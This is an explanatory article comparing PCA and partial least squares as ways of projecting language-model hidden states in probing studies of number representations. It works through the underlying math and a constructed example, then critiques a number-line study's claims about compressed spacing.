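# PCA versus partial least squares in probing studies: when the two projections disagree about structure in a model's representations

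## Reading order and spacing off a projection of hidden states

Principal component analysis (PCA) and partial least squares (PLS) are statistical methods that reduce data with many dimensions to a few. Researchers use both to study how a language model represents an ordered quantity, such as a number, a city's population or a person's year of birth. They record the model's internal activity for many values of the quantity, project it onto one or two directions, and check whether the values fall in order and how far apart they lie. The two methods can give different results for the same model. For instance, *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) found that large numbers crowd together under PCA but much less under PLS.

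### Hidden states and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) mainly studies two models with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per hidden state. Each token in these models has 33 hidden states, one from each layer plus the vector that enters the first layer.

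A researcher therefore has to pick a layer and a token before measuring anything, and the choice varies between studies. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) used the last digit of each number in an addition question. AlQuabeh and colleagues used the equals sign at the end of a prompt that the model completes by repeating a number.

Activations don't come with labels such as "size of the number", so researchers use probing to test what they can recover from the whole list of activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the usual method, which is to generate a trained model's representations for many inputs and train a second model, the probe, to predict some property from them. If the probe predicts well, the representations contain information about the property. When the property is a number or a year, the probe is a regression, and the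 quantity it predicts is called the target. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, use "encoded" as shorthand for "easily extracted" and point out that a model can encode a property without the property affecting its output. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses the property. A probe's accuracy also reveals little about how the hidden states are arranged. Two models could allow equally good predictions of a number while arranging the numbers quite differently. Seeing the arrangement requires looking at the hidden states themselves, which have to be projected because nobody can plot 4,096 dimensions.

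### Two directions through one cloud

We can treat each hidden state as a point, so a thousand prompts give a cloud of a thousand points. A projection drops each point perpendicularly onto a line through the cloud, and the point's position along that line is its score. The score is a weighted sum of the activations, and the line's direction supplies the weights. PCA and PLS both compute scores this way, but they choose the direction differently.

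PCA finds the direction along which the points spread out most, called the first principal component or PC1. Further components follow in order of spread, each uncorrelated with the ones before it. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, illustrate the method with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The first component was a weighted average of all nine measurements, in effect the overall size of the tooth, although nobody had supplied size as a variable. PCA is target-blind because it uses only the data, so the sign of a component is arbitrary. A number line that runs from right to left on a PCA plot is therefore the same finding as one that runs from left to right.

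The first PLS component is the direction in the hidden states whose scores have the largest covariance with the target. Covariance depends on both how closely the scores track the target and how widely they are spread, so a large spread helps only if the scores also track the target. A linear probe also uses the target to choose a direction. Heinzerling and Inui wanted directions related to the years and populations that a model gives as answers. They considered PCA the obvious choice for finding linear structure but rejected it because it offers no way to direct the search towards those answers.

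PCA and partial least squares are both linear projections of the same hidden states, so the gap between two hidden states' scores is only the part of their separation that runs along the chosen direction. Two hidden states can be far apart and still have almost the same score.

### Decodable, in order, evenly spaced

Claims about number representations tend to conflate three properties that do not always occur together. The value may be decodable, meaning that some procedure recovers it from the hidden state. The values may have ordinal structure, meaning that they lie in order along a direction, with gaps of any size. The gaps may also follow a particular scale. The distance between the positions of *a* and *b* is proportional to |*a* − *b*| on a linear scale, to |log *a* − log *b*| on a logarithmic scale, and to |*aᵏ* − *bᵏ*| on a power-law scale with fixed exponent *k*. An exponent between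 0 and 1 compresses the scale less than a logarithm does.

The table places five numbers on a line from 0 to 100 in four ways. The power law here is the square root. The last three columns give measures of fit.

| Arrangement | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Spearman correlation | R², value | R², logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | 50 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
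| Linear | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Power law | 0 | 2 | 9 | 31 | 100 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |

The numbers can be decoded from every row. In the scrambled row, a straight-line fit would fail, but each number has its own place, so anyone with a list of the places can read the number back. The other three rows are all perfectly ordered but differ in spacing, so showing that the numbers fall in order does not show whether they are compressed.

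The standard measure of order is the Spearman rank correlation. It replaces the values and the scores by their ranks (smallest, second smallest and so on) and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R(X), R(Y))}{\sigma(R(X))\,\sigma(R(Y))}$$

ρ is 1 for perfect order and −1 for perfectly reversed order, which are equivalent for PCA. Because ranks discard the gaps between values, ρ cannot distinguish the last three rows of the table. It can also be high when much of the order is missing. Suppose a researcher samples the same number of values from each of five very different magnitude ranges, and the projection puts the five groups in the right order but shuffles the values within each group at random. The expected ρ is still about 0.96, since for *k* groups it is roughly 1 − 1/*k*². Such a high ρ is good evidence that the projection orders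 the groups, but it is no evidence of order within them.

R², the coefficient of determination, measures how well predictions match a target. With *y* for the true values, *ŷ* for the predictions and *ȳ* for the mean of the true values,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model that always predicts the mean, and negative for a worse one, which can easily happen on held-out data (examples not used in the fitting). Heinzerling and Inui predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91 from seven PLS components of Llama-2-13B's hidden states, which have 5,120 activations each.

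In the table, R² measures how well a straight line fits the relationship between position and value, or between position and the logarithm of the value. It is sensitive to spacing, but less than one might hope. The square-root arrangement puts 1,000 at 31, where even spacing would put it at 10, yet a straight line still reaches an R² of 0.96 because the single point at 10,000 dominates the calculation. Comparing the two R² values is more informative than looking at either alone, but it only ranks the scales that someone has tried.

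Explained variance is the share of the hidden states' total variance, over all dimensions, that lies along the chosen directions. It is easily confused with R², which concerns the variance of the target, but neither quantity determines the other. A direction that holds one per cent of the hidden states' variance may predict the target number almost perfectly, while PC1 may hold half the variance and reflect sentence length. AlQuabeh and colleagues use "explained variance" for both the variance share under PCA and R² under PLS, so their PCA and PLS figures are not directly comparable.

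For the fossil teeth, the first two components accounted for 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot lost very little. Two components rarely capture that much of the variance in hidden states. *NumerosityVLM* (2026), a benchmark of how models that take both images and text represent quantity, includes PC1 projections of the numbers 1 to 100 in the language models inside them. For Qwen2-7B, the Spearman correlation was 0.94, the logarithmic R² 0.95 and the linear R² 0.76, while PC1 held only 27% of the variance. PC1 largely preserves the order of the numbers, and a logarithmic scale fits their spacing better than a linear one, but nearly three quarters of the variance in the hidden states lies in directions that the plot does not show. For CLIP, another model in the same comparison, the linear R² was 0.37 and the logarithmic R² 0.17, so neither scale seems to describe the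 positions well.

The order visible in a projection can be real even if the projection captures little of the variance. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) describes a two-dimensional PCA map of numbers in Qwen2.5-Math that kept the numbers in a stable order despite capturing limited variance.

### Why logarithmic, and why linear

The idea that a model might space large numbers more closely than small ones comes from psychology. In the nineteenth century Ernst Heinrich Weber observed that the smallest difference a person can notice between two stimuli is a roughly constant proportion of their size. If the proportion is 20%, a person can just tell 10 from 12 and 100 from 120. Gustav Fechner turned this into a scale by counting each just-noticeable step as one unit of sensation. If each step increases the stimulus by a proportion *k*, then *n* steps from *S*₀ lead to *S*₀(1 + *k*)ⁿ,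 so the number of steps to a stimulus *S* is log(*S*/*S*₀)/log(1 + *k*). At 20% it takes about 12.6 steps to get from 10 to 100, and the same number to get from 100 to 1,000.

Psychologists applied the scale to numbers and called the result the mental number line. Young children asked to mark numbers on a line from 0 to 100 may put 10 near the middle. In *Log or Linear?* (2008), Dehaene, Izard and colleagues gave a similar task to 33 adults and children of the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people with little access to schooling. They put 3 or 4 in the middle of the range from 1 to 10. American adults spaced number words evenly, but they too compressed the larger numbers when given sequences of tones or sets of 10 to 100 dots, which are hard to count.

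Researchers still dispute what this reveals about the inner scale. Dotan and Dehaene (2016), in *On the origins of logarithmic number to position mapping*, note that an evenly spaced line fits human behaviour equally well if the noise on it grows in proportion to the number. *Money counts* reports that others attribute the pointing patterns to strategies such as proportional reasoning. With a language model, researchers can inspect the representation directly and measure gaps and scatter separately, once they have chosen a direction to measure along.

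The distribution of numbers in text also gives a reason to expect compression in a system that learns from it. Cacioli counted about six million integers between 1 and 1,000 in web documents and found that their frequency falls off as a power law, with small numbers far more common than large ones. According to efficient coding theory, a system with limited capacity does best to represent its most frequent inputs at the finest resolution, which for this distribution gives an approximately logarithmic scale. Cacioli accepts that the argument is correlational for models, since nobody varied the distribution and retrained them.

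The opposing view, that models encode numbers linearly, comes from probes. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states from three models, using addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, and probes with an extra non-linear layer were not clearly better. They concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly linear.

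Their target, however, was the base-2 logarithm of the number in every experiment, chosen for numerical stability because the raw values span so many orders of magnitude. "Linear" here means that a weighted sum of activations recovers log₂ of the number. If the readout were perfect, the numbers would be *logarithmically* spaced along the probe's direction. The choice of target also helps explain why fewer than half of the predictions came within 1% of the true number. R² measures errors relative to a range of about 30 doublings, whereas a 1% error is about a seventieth of one doubling, so a probe can have a very high R² and still miss most numbers by more than 1%.

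*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also fits linear probes to base-2 logarithms, but it states the result more carefully, reporting that *log-magnitudes* are encoded linearly. Some later accounts lose this distinction. Cacioli, who regards the whole dispute as methodological, writes that Zhu and colleagues found linear target functions to work better than logarithmic ones, but the method Zhu's group published contains no such comparison. The two camps are therefore much closer than their titles suggest. The probe results do not establish logarithmic spacing either, because the probes were trained to predict logarithms.

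The spacing between projected numbers depends on the direction of projection. Suppose hidden states have only two activations, the first proportional to the logarithm of the number and the second to the number itself. The five numbers from the table then lie on a curve. Projecting them onto the first axis gives the positions in the logarithmic row, and projecting them onto the second gives those in the linear row. Both projections are accurate, so whether the model compresses large numbers has no answer until someone specifies which direction matters and why. In a real model, which has thousands of axes, PCA chooses a direction by variance and PLS by covariance with a target that the researcher supplied. When only one of them shows compression, the researcher has to say which projection supports the claim.

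## How PCA and PLS choose a direction, and when they must differ

PCA and PLS each return a direction and a list of scores, so we can compare them exactly by writing down what each one maximises. We put the hidden states of *n* prompts in a table *X*, with one row per prompt and one column per activation, and the *n* target values in a column *y*. We then subtract the mean from every column of *X* and from *y*, which centres the data at zero without changing the distances between prompts. A direction is a list of weights *w*, one per activation, and the scores along it are *Xw*.

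### The two objectives

PCA looks for the direction whose scores have the greatest variance:

$$\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1}\ \mathrm{Var}(Xw)$$

The condition ‖*w*‖ = 1 is needed because doubling every weight would otherwise quadruple the variance. PC1 does not depend on the target, so it stays the same if a researcher replaces the target values with their logarithms or shuffles them among the prompts.

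The first PLS component maximises covariance instead:

$$\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1}\ \mathrm{Cov}(Xw, y), \qquad \text{solved by}\quad w = \frac{X^\top y}{\lVert X^\top y\rVert}$$

The covariance that PLS maximizes is, up to a constant, the dot product of *w* with the fixed vector *Xᵀy*, so the best *w* of length 1 points in the same direction as *Xᵀy* and can be computed directly. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026), which develops significance tests for PLS components, starts from the same formula.

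*Xᵀy* is a sum of hidden states, each multiplied by its centred target, so prompts with extreme targets count most. The first PLS component therefore depends on whether the target is on a raw or logarithmic scale. The numbers 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 have a mean of 22,222, and the centred raw targets are about −22,200, −22,100, −21,200, −12,200 and 77,800. The resulting direction runs roughly from the average hidden state for the four smaller numbers to the hidden state for 100,000. With base-10 logarithms, the centred targets are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the two ends count equally. Two researchers can therefore get quite different first PLS components from the same hidden states if one uses raw targets and the other uses logarithms.

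The PLS objective is a compromise between two simpler ones. del Val, Berrendero and Suárez (2023), in *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution*, write the squared covariance of a score *t* with the target as a product:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(t, y)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(t)\,\mathrm{Corr}(t, y)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(y)$$

The last factor is the same for every direction. Maximising the first factor alone gives PCA, and maximising the correlation alone gives ordinary least squares, the usual method for fitting a linear probe. PLS maximises the product, so it can choose a direction with a lower correlation if the variance is high enough. For example, if one direction has nine times the variance of another and half the correlation, its product is 9 × (½)² = 2.25 times as large.

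Stone and Brooks turned this trade-off into a dial, which they called continuum regression. In the notation of *Functional continuum regression* (2019), the direction maximises

$$(w^\top X^\top y)^2\,(w^\top X^\top X w)^{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}-1}$$

where the first bracket is proportional to the covariance and the second to the variance of the scores. At α = 0 the exponent is −1, which divides out the variance and leaves the squared correlation, so the result is least squares. At α = ½ the exponent is zero and the result is PLS. As α approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit, the variance swamps everything else, and the result approaches PCA. The three methods are settings of one criterion that differ in how much the variance of the hidden states counts.

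### The same comparison in terms of positions

A number-line plot shows scores, and to compare those we need the singular value decomposition, which splits the table into a sum of one-directional pieces:

$$X = USV^\top = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each *v*ᵢ is a direction in activation space, perpendicular to the others. Each *u*ᵢ is a list of *n* numbers giving the prompts' positions along *v*ᵢ, rescaled to length 1, and the singular value *s*ᵢ restores the scale. The pieces are the principal components, ordered from the largest *s*ᵢ to the smallest. The scores on the *k*-th component are *sₖuₖ*, the form that *Applying stability selection to consistently estimate sparse principal components* starts from. That component's share of the variance is *sₖ*² divided by the sum of all the *s*ᵢ².

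Substituting the decomposition into the solutions gives the scores of each method, up to an overall scale:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{PC1:}\quad & u_1 \\
\text{first PLS component:}\quad & XX^\top y = \sum_i s_i^2\,(u_i\cdot y)\,u_i \\
\text{least squares:}\quad & \sum_i (u_i\cdot y)\,u_i
\end{aligned}
$$

The dot product *u*ᵢ·*y* measures how much of the pattern *u*ᵢ the target contains. Least squares weights each available pattern by exactly this amount. PLS also multiplies each weight by *s*ᵢ², so a pattern with little variance in the hidden states contributes little even if it closely resembles the target. PC1 uses only *u*₁, the largest pattern, and ignores the target. Repeatedly multiplying the least-squares weights by *s*ᵢ² would make *u*₁ increasingly dominant and eventually leave only *u*₁, provided that *u*₁·*y* is not zero. The first PLS component applies this multiplication once,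 which places it between least squares and PCA.

The least-squares fit does not depend on the singular values, so stretching one direction of activation space a thousandfold changes PC1 and the PLS scores but not the fit. The fit shows which patterns are present in the hidden states, but not how much of the hidden states' variance those patterns account for.

It carries even less information when activations outnumber prompts. Centring removes one degree of freedom, so *n* points can vary in at most *n* − 1 independent dimensions. When they vary in all *n* − 1, as a thousand different prompts with 4,096 activations each normally will, the patterns *u*ᵢ can be combined to produce any centred list of *n* numbers, and the sum Σ(*u*ᵢ·*y*)*u*ᵢ equals *y* itself. Least squares then spaces the numbers logarithmically if the target is the logarithm, evenly if it is the raw value, and at random if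 someone has shuffled it. Only held-out data can show whether such a fit reflects real structure. Infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and *A unified framework for the study of the PLS estimator's properties* (Blazère, Gamboa and Loubes, 2014) defines the least squares solution in this case as the shortest of them.

The factor *s*ᵢ² somewhat limits how closely the first PLS component can fit an arbitrary target, but only because the singular values differ in size. If they were all equal in the case just described, *XXᵀy* would be proportional to *y*, and a single PLS component would also reproduce any target the researcher supplied.

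Many linear probes lie between PLS and least squares. *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation* (Lu, Goodhill and Hu, 2026) compares regression methods by the factor each applies to the least-squares coefficient along every principal component. For ridge regression, which penalises large weights by an amount μ, the factor is *s*ᵢ²/(*s*ᵢ² + μ) when *s*ᵢ² and μ are on the same scale. With a tiny penalty, the factor is close to 1 and the probe is nearly the least-squares solution. With a very large penalty, the factor is nearly proportional to *s*ᵢ², and the probe points in nearly the same direction as the first PLS component. A probe trained from zero weights by gradient descent on the squared error also moves from the PLS direction toward least squares, since its first step is proportional to *Xᵀy* and its later steps approach the least-squares solution. Linear probes in two papers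 can therefore weight the hidden states' variance quite differently, depending on the penalty and on when training stopped.

### Deflation and the later components

A single PLS component rarely predicts the target as well as the hidden states allow, so researchers usually extract several. The standard algorithm, NIPALS (non-linear iterative partial least squares), repeats four steps, which del Val and colleagues set out for a single numerical target:

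1. Compute the weights *w* = *Xᵀy*/‖*Xᵀy*‖.
2. Compute the scores *t* = *Xw*.
3. Regress every activation on the scores. The coefficients, *p* = *Xᵀt*/(*tᵀt*), are called loadings.
4. Subtract the part that the scores account for, replacing *X* by *X* − *tpᵀ*, and go back to the first step.

The fourth step, deflation, leaves every activation uncorrelated with *t*, so the next component's scores are uncorrelated with those of the previous one. The next component is the direction in which the remaining activations have the largest covariance with the part of the target that the earlier scores did not predict. PCA allows a similar subtraction, but its next pattern is always *u*₂, then *u*₃, regardless of their relevance to the target.

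To predict *y*, PLS regression fits least squares to the first *k* score lists. These lists span the same set as *XXᵀy*, (*XXᵀ*)²*y* and so on up to (*XXᵀ*)ᵏ*y*, which mathematicians call a Krylov space. Each multiplication by *XXᵀ* multiplies pattern *u*ᵢ by another *s*ᵢ², so the prediction has the form

$$\hat y_k = \sum_i f_k(s_i^2)\,(u_i\cdot y)\,u_i$$

where *fₖ* is a polynomial of degree *k* with no constant term. PLS picks the polynomial that makes the prediction closest to *y*. Least squares corresponds to *f* = 1 for every pattern. With one component the polynomial is a straight line through the origin and cannot equal 1 at two different values of *s*ᵢ². With two components it is a parabola and can equal 1 at two values. Each further component lets it hit another. As del Val and colleagues prove, PLS coincides with least squares once the number of components reaches the number of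 distinct eigenvalues *s*ᵢ².

How many components PLS needs depends on how the eigenvalues cluster. In a simulation, del Val and colleagues drew 1,000 samples with 30 predictors. When all 30 eigenvalues lay close to 5, one PLS component gave very accurate predictions. When the eigenvalues were evenly spread from 2.5 to 7.5, PLS needed more components. With the tight cluster, the R² of regression on principal components rose in proportion to the number of components, because each one held about the same share of the useful variance and the nearly equal eigenvalues gave no meaningful order for adding them.

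For any number of components, PLS fits the training data at least as closely as regression on the same number of principal components, a known result that Blazère and colleagues derive in a new way. They also mention real data sets in which the lowest-variance principal components were highly correlated with the target, which is the worst case for principal component regression because it starts with the highest-variance components. A closer fit to the training data does not guarantee better predictions on new data. According to Lu and colleagues, the error of PLS on new observations first falls as components are added, then rises towards that of least squares. The number of components therefore acts as a penalty setting, much like μ in ridge regression.

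For most of the numeric properties Heinzerling and Inui tested, PLS regression needed far fewer components than regression on principal components. Across their models, two to six PLS components reached 95% of the best R², and two or three reached 80%. They describe this as numeric information lying in subspaces of two to six dimensions. But a PLS regression on a single numerical target always produces a single list of weights, however many components it uses. Projecting the hidden states onto that one direction gives the same predictions, apart from a constant and a scale. Two to six is the number of steps PLS takes to reach a good direction, and it depends on the correlations among the activations as well as on the property.

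Lenartowicz and Plisiecki demonstrate the effect with word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in older language software. They simulated targets from 300-dimensional vectors for 4,000 words and compared the PLS weights with a lightly penalised least-squares solution. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.69 with one PLS component and at least 0.98 with ten. The later components improved the predictions even though the target depended on a single combination of the predictors, so it would be a mistake to interpret each component as a separate dimension along which the model represents the target.

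### Why the two methods agree on a straight line

Suppose the hidden states for all the values lie exactly on one straight line in activation space. The positions along the line may be evenly spaced, logarithmic or scrambled. Let *v* be a vector of length 1 along the line and *p* the list of centred positions, so that *X* = *pvᵀ*. Such a table has rank one, meaning that it varies in a single dimension. For any direction *w*, the scores are

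$$Xw = p\,(v\cdot w)$$

The bracket is a single number, so every projection shows the same positions, shrunk by a common factor and perhaps reversed, unless *w* is perpendicular to the line and all the scores are zero. PCA chooses *w* = *v* or −*v* because this makes the common factor as large as possible. PLS computes *Xᵀy* = *v*(*p*·*y*), which also points along *v* or −*v* unless the target is uncorrelated with the positions. In that case *Xᵀy* = 0 and PLS has no first component. For every other target, the ratios between the gaps are identical under both methods.

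If the model placed the numbers on a single line with logarithmic spacing, PLS would return logarithmic spacing even with the raw value as its target. The only sign that the target was a poor match would be a mediocre R². So when PCA and PLS give different spacing in data with no noise around each number's position, the hidden states must vary in more than one dimension.

More than one dimension is necessary for disagreement but does not guarantee it. We can bound how far the two methods diverge. Let ρ be the correlation between the PC1 scores and the target, and φ the angle between the PC1 scores and the first PLS scores, so that cos φ is the correlation between them. Since no pattern after the first gets a factor larger than *s*₂², the PLS formula implies

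$$\tan\varphi \;\le\; \frac{s_2^2}{s_1^2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{|\rho|}$$

PCA and PLS can disagree strongly only when the second component's variance is comparable to the first's and PC1 leaves part of the target unexplained. In Tecator, a set of near-infrared spectra that is one of Lenartowicz and Plisiecki's test cases, PC1 holds 98.6% of the variance. Even if PC1 correlated with some target at only 0.5, the bound would put the correlation between the PCA and PLS scores above 0.999. In hidden states, PC1's share of the variance can be much smaller. It was 27% for Qwen2-7B in the NumerosityVLM benchmark, and with a share that small the bound rules out very little.

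Noise complicates the argument because it adds dimensions of its own. Suppose the true positions lie on a line, and every one of *d* activations also carries independent noise with variance σ². On average, the first PLS scores are then proportional to

$$XX^\top y \;\approx\; (p\cdot y)\,p + d\sigma^2\,y$$

The second term is the target itself. It arises because each hidden state, including its noise, contributes to the PLS direction in proportion to its target. When we project that hidden state onto the direction, its noise lines up with its own contribution. PLS scores on the data used for fitting therefore mix the true positions with the target. PCA has no such bias towards the target, although noise can still tilt its direction.

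The size of the leak depends on the number of prompts. Suppose the true positions are logarithmic and the target is raw, so that the two correlate at 0.76 for five powers of ten, and the noise has the same total variance as the line. With five prompts, the true positions outweigh the target by only 3.8 to 1 when both are on the same scale. With a thousand prompts spread equally over the same five numbers, the ratio is 760 to 1. But if the line holds just 1% of the variance and noise holds the rest, a thousand prompts give a ratio of about 8 to 1. PCA and PLS could therefore disagree modestly in noisy hidden states without any second dimension related to the number.

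### Five numbers on a curve

A constructed example, which describes no real model, shows the effect a second dimension can have without noise. In it, the numbers 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 each have a hidden state with two activations. The first is the centred base-10 logarithm, *L* = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2). The second is γ*q*, where *q* = (2, −1, −2, −1, 2) and γ is a constant we can vary. Since *q* = *L*² − 2, the five points lie on a parabola, and γ controls how sharply it bends.

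*L* and *q* are uncorrelated, so the two activations are also the two principal components. The squared entries of *L* add up to 10 and those of γ*q* to 14γ². At γ = 0.5 the second sum is 3.5, so PC1 is the logarithmic axis and explains 10/13.5, or 74%, of the variance.

PLS on the raw target uses two dot products, *L*·*y* = 209,880 and *q*·*y* = 187,920. They give *Xᵀy* = (209,880, 93,960), a direction about 24° away from PC1, and scores proportional to *L* + 0.224*q*. The table compares the gaps between neighbouring numbers, with each projection scaled so that 10 and 100,000 are 4 apart, as they are in the full space.

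| At γ = 0.5 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | R², raw value | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 74% |
| PLS, log target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 74% |
| PLS, raw target | 0.33 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.67 | 0.78 | 66% |
| Least squares, raw target | −0.92 | 0.36 | 1.64 | 2.92 | 0.91 | 44% |
| Distance in the full space | 1.80 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.80 | | 100% |

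On PC1 the gaps are equal, which for powers of ten means perfectly logarithmic spacing. The usual summary of such gaps is the scaling rate index β, the ratio of each gap to the one before. For groups centred on powers of ten, β is 1 for logarithmic spacing, as on PC1, and 10 for linear spacing. For PLS on the raw target, β is about 1.55 if we fit a geometric sequence to the four gaps by least squares, or 1.72 if we take the geometric mean of the three ratios. No single β describes these gaps, because they grow by equal amounts of about 0.45, so the ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.4 along the line. From the same five points, a researcher using PCA would report logarithmic compression, and one using PLS on the raw target would report much less of it.

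The two sets of scores correlate at 0.97, even though the largest gap is five times the smallest in one projection and all the gaps are equal in the other.

PLS on the log target gives exactly the same result as PCA, partly because the example makes the logarithm coincide with one principal component and leaves it uncorrelated with the other. In a real model, the log target would probably correlate with several components, and PLS would mix them.

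Neither spacing matches the distances between the hidden states. In the full space, the steps at both ends are 1.80 long and the two in the middle are 1.12. PC1 discards the bend and makes all four equal. PLS on the raw target projects the parabola onto a tilted direction, which makes the arm with the large numbers longer relative to the arm with the small ones. The step from 10 to 100 is one of the two longest in the full space but the shortest in this projection. The distances don't support calling either projection the model's number line.

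Least squares on the raw target goes further in the same direction, weighting the two patterns by how much of each the target contains, without the factor *s*ᵢ². Its scores are proportional to *L* + 0.64*q*. Its R² of 0.91 is the highest in the table, but it puts the numbers in the wrong order. It predicts about 7,100 for 10, −12,200 for 100 and −4,600 for 1,000. These errors reduce R² only slightly because 100,000 dominates the calculation and the fit predicts 91,000 for it.

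Along *L* + *rq*, the four gaps are 1 − 3*r*, 1 − *r*, 1 + *r* and 1 + 3*r*, so the order breaks when *r* exceeds ⅓ and the first gap turns negative. Least squares gives *r* = 0.64. With one component, PLS multiplies this by 3.5/10, the ratio of the two variances, which gives 0.224 and preserves the order. Adding a second component reproduces least squares exactly, because there are only two distinct eigenvalues here. This raises R² from 0.78 to 0.91 but scrambles the order of the three smallest numbers in the predictions.

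At γ = 1 the parabola bends more sharply, and PCA now fails. The two sums of squares are 10 and 14, so PC1 switches to the second activation, which has 58% of the variance. Its scores are (2, −1, −2, −1, 2), a U shape in which 10 and 100,000 share one position and 100 and 10,000 share another. Their Spearman correlation with the number is zero. The hidden states still preserve the order along the logarithmic axis, which is now the second principal component. PLS on the log target recovers the order, with equal gaps as before.

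PLS on the raw target does not recover the order. The variance ratio that damped the bend at γ = 0.5 now amplifies it, and the scores become proportional to *L* + 0.90*q*. The number 10 again scores above 100 and 1,000, this time with one component and an R² of 0.88. A target-aware projection can recover an order that PC1 does not show, but in this example only if the target is the logarithm.

PC1 switches at γ = √(10/14), or about 0.85. At that value both activations have the same variance, so every direction is equally good for PCA and PC1 is arbitrary. The covariance matrix then has only one distinct eigenvalue, so the first PLS component on the raw target is already the least-squares fit.

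Scaling can create this situation by accident. *Dimension reduction techniques for the integrative analysis of multi-omics data* defines PCA on columns divided by their standard deviations, a common choice when the columns have different units. In the five-number example, that division gives the two activations equal variance for every γ. As a result, PC1 no longer leans toward the logarithmic axis, and PLS on the raw target misplaces the number 10. Heinzerling and Inui computed their PLS components with scikit-learn, whose PLS regression divides each activation by its standard deviation by default, whereas its PCA only subtracts the mean. A researcher who runs both with the default settings is therefore comparing the methods on differently scaled hidden states.

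## The number-line study that found compression under PCA and less under PLS

AlQuabeh and colleagues tested whether language models place numbers on something like the human mental number line. They checked whether the numbers fall in order along a projection and whether the distance between consecutive numbers shrinks as the numbers grow. They concluded that PCA and PLS both recover the order but that "only PCA captures systematic sublinearity", meaning compressed spacing. But on the scale they defined, the PLS positions are also compressed in five of the six models, so their own measurements don't support the word "only".

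### A copying task

The six models are GPT-2 Large, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, all of which are open. AlQuabeh and colleagues sampled numbers in groups around successive powers of ten and put each one in a prompt of the form "a=a, b=b, x=", where *a* and *b* are example numbers and *x* is the number under study. A model that follows the pattern completes the prompt by repeating *x*. They discarded the numbers that a model failed to repeat and recorded the hidden state at the final equals sign for the rest.

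The filter ensures that the model has access to *x*, but not that the hidden state at the equals sign contains the size of *x*. At the equals sign, the model only has to produce the first token of its copy. Mistral-7B gives every digit its own token, according to the token lists in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), so its copies of 102 and 10,250 begin with the same token. The Llama-3 tokenizer splits large numbers into chunks of three digits, as *Convergent Evolution* (2026) notes, so the first token contains more of the number. Under either tokenizer, the first token doesn't determine how large the number is. If a projection at the equals sign orders the numbers by size, the hidden state there contains more information than the model needs to produce the next token.

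For each layer, the researchers projected the hidden states onto one dimension, once with PCA and once with PLS. The PLS target was the number itself, not its logarithm. For each model, they reported the PCA result from the layer where PC1 had the largest share of the variance and the PLS result from the layer with the highest R². Where possible, they averaged three runs. They also ran the procedure on random strings of letters as a control.

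### What β measures

To summarise the spacing, they introduced the scaling rate index β. If $\bar z_i$ is the mean score of the group around $10^i$, then β is the growth factor in

$$|\bar z_{i+1}-\bar z_i| \approx \alpha\,\beta^{\,i}$$

where α only sets the units. Logarithmic spacing again gives a β of 1 and linear spacing a β of 10.

A β of 2 might look like a clear departure from the logarithmic value, but it is still very far from linear. Converting β to the exponent of a power law makes this easier to see. If positions follow the *k*-th power of the number, a tenfold increase in the number multiplies the gaps by 10ᵏ, so

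$$k = \log_{10}\beta$$

Linear spacing has *k* = 1. Square-root spacing has *k* = 0.5, which corresponds to a β of 3.16. A β of 2 gives *k* = 0.30, which is slightly flatter than a cube root. Logarithmic spacing is the limit as *k* approaches 0.

When β is below 1, the number line is more compressed than a logarithmic one, and the gaps shrink so quickly that its total length is finite. With β = 0.54, the lowest value in the copying task, and a first gap of 1, the number 100,000 lies 1.99 units from 10 and a billion lies 2.16 units from it. No number could lie more than 2.18 units from 10.

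The paper also describes the fit a second way, with the geometric sequence fitted to the group means instead of the gaps between them. The two fits give different results. Group means at 1, 2, 3 and 4 are evenly spaced, so their gaps give β = 1, but a geometric sequence fitted to the means gives about 1.5. Adding 10 to all four means changes the second value to about 1.08, though the spacing is the same. PCA and PLS both centre the data, which makes the zero point of their scores arbitrary, so only the fit to the gaps has a fixed interpretation.

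### Results for numbers

The two methods compare as follows across the six models.

| | PCA | PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Target | none | raw number |
| Layer reported | largest variance share on PC1 | highest R² |
| β | 0.54 to 1.33 | 1.15 to 14.87 |
| Exponent, log₁₀β | −0.27 to 0.12 | 0.06 to 1.17 |
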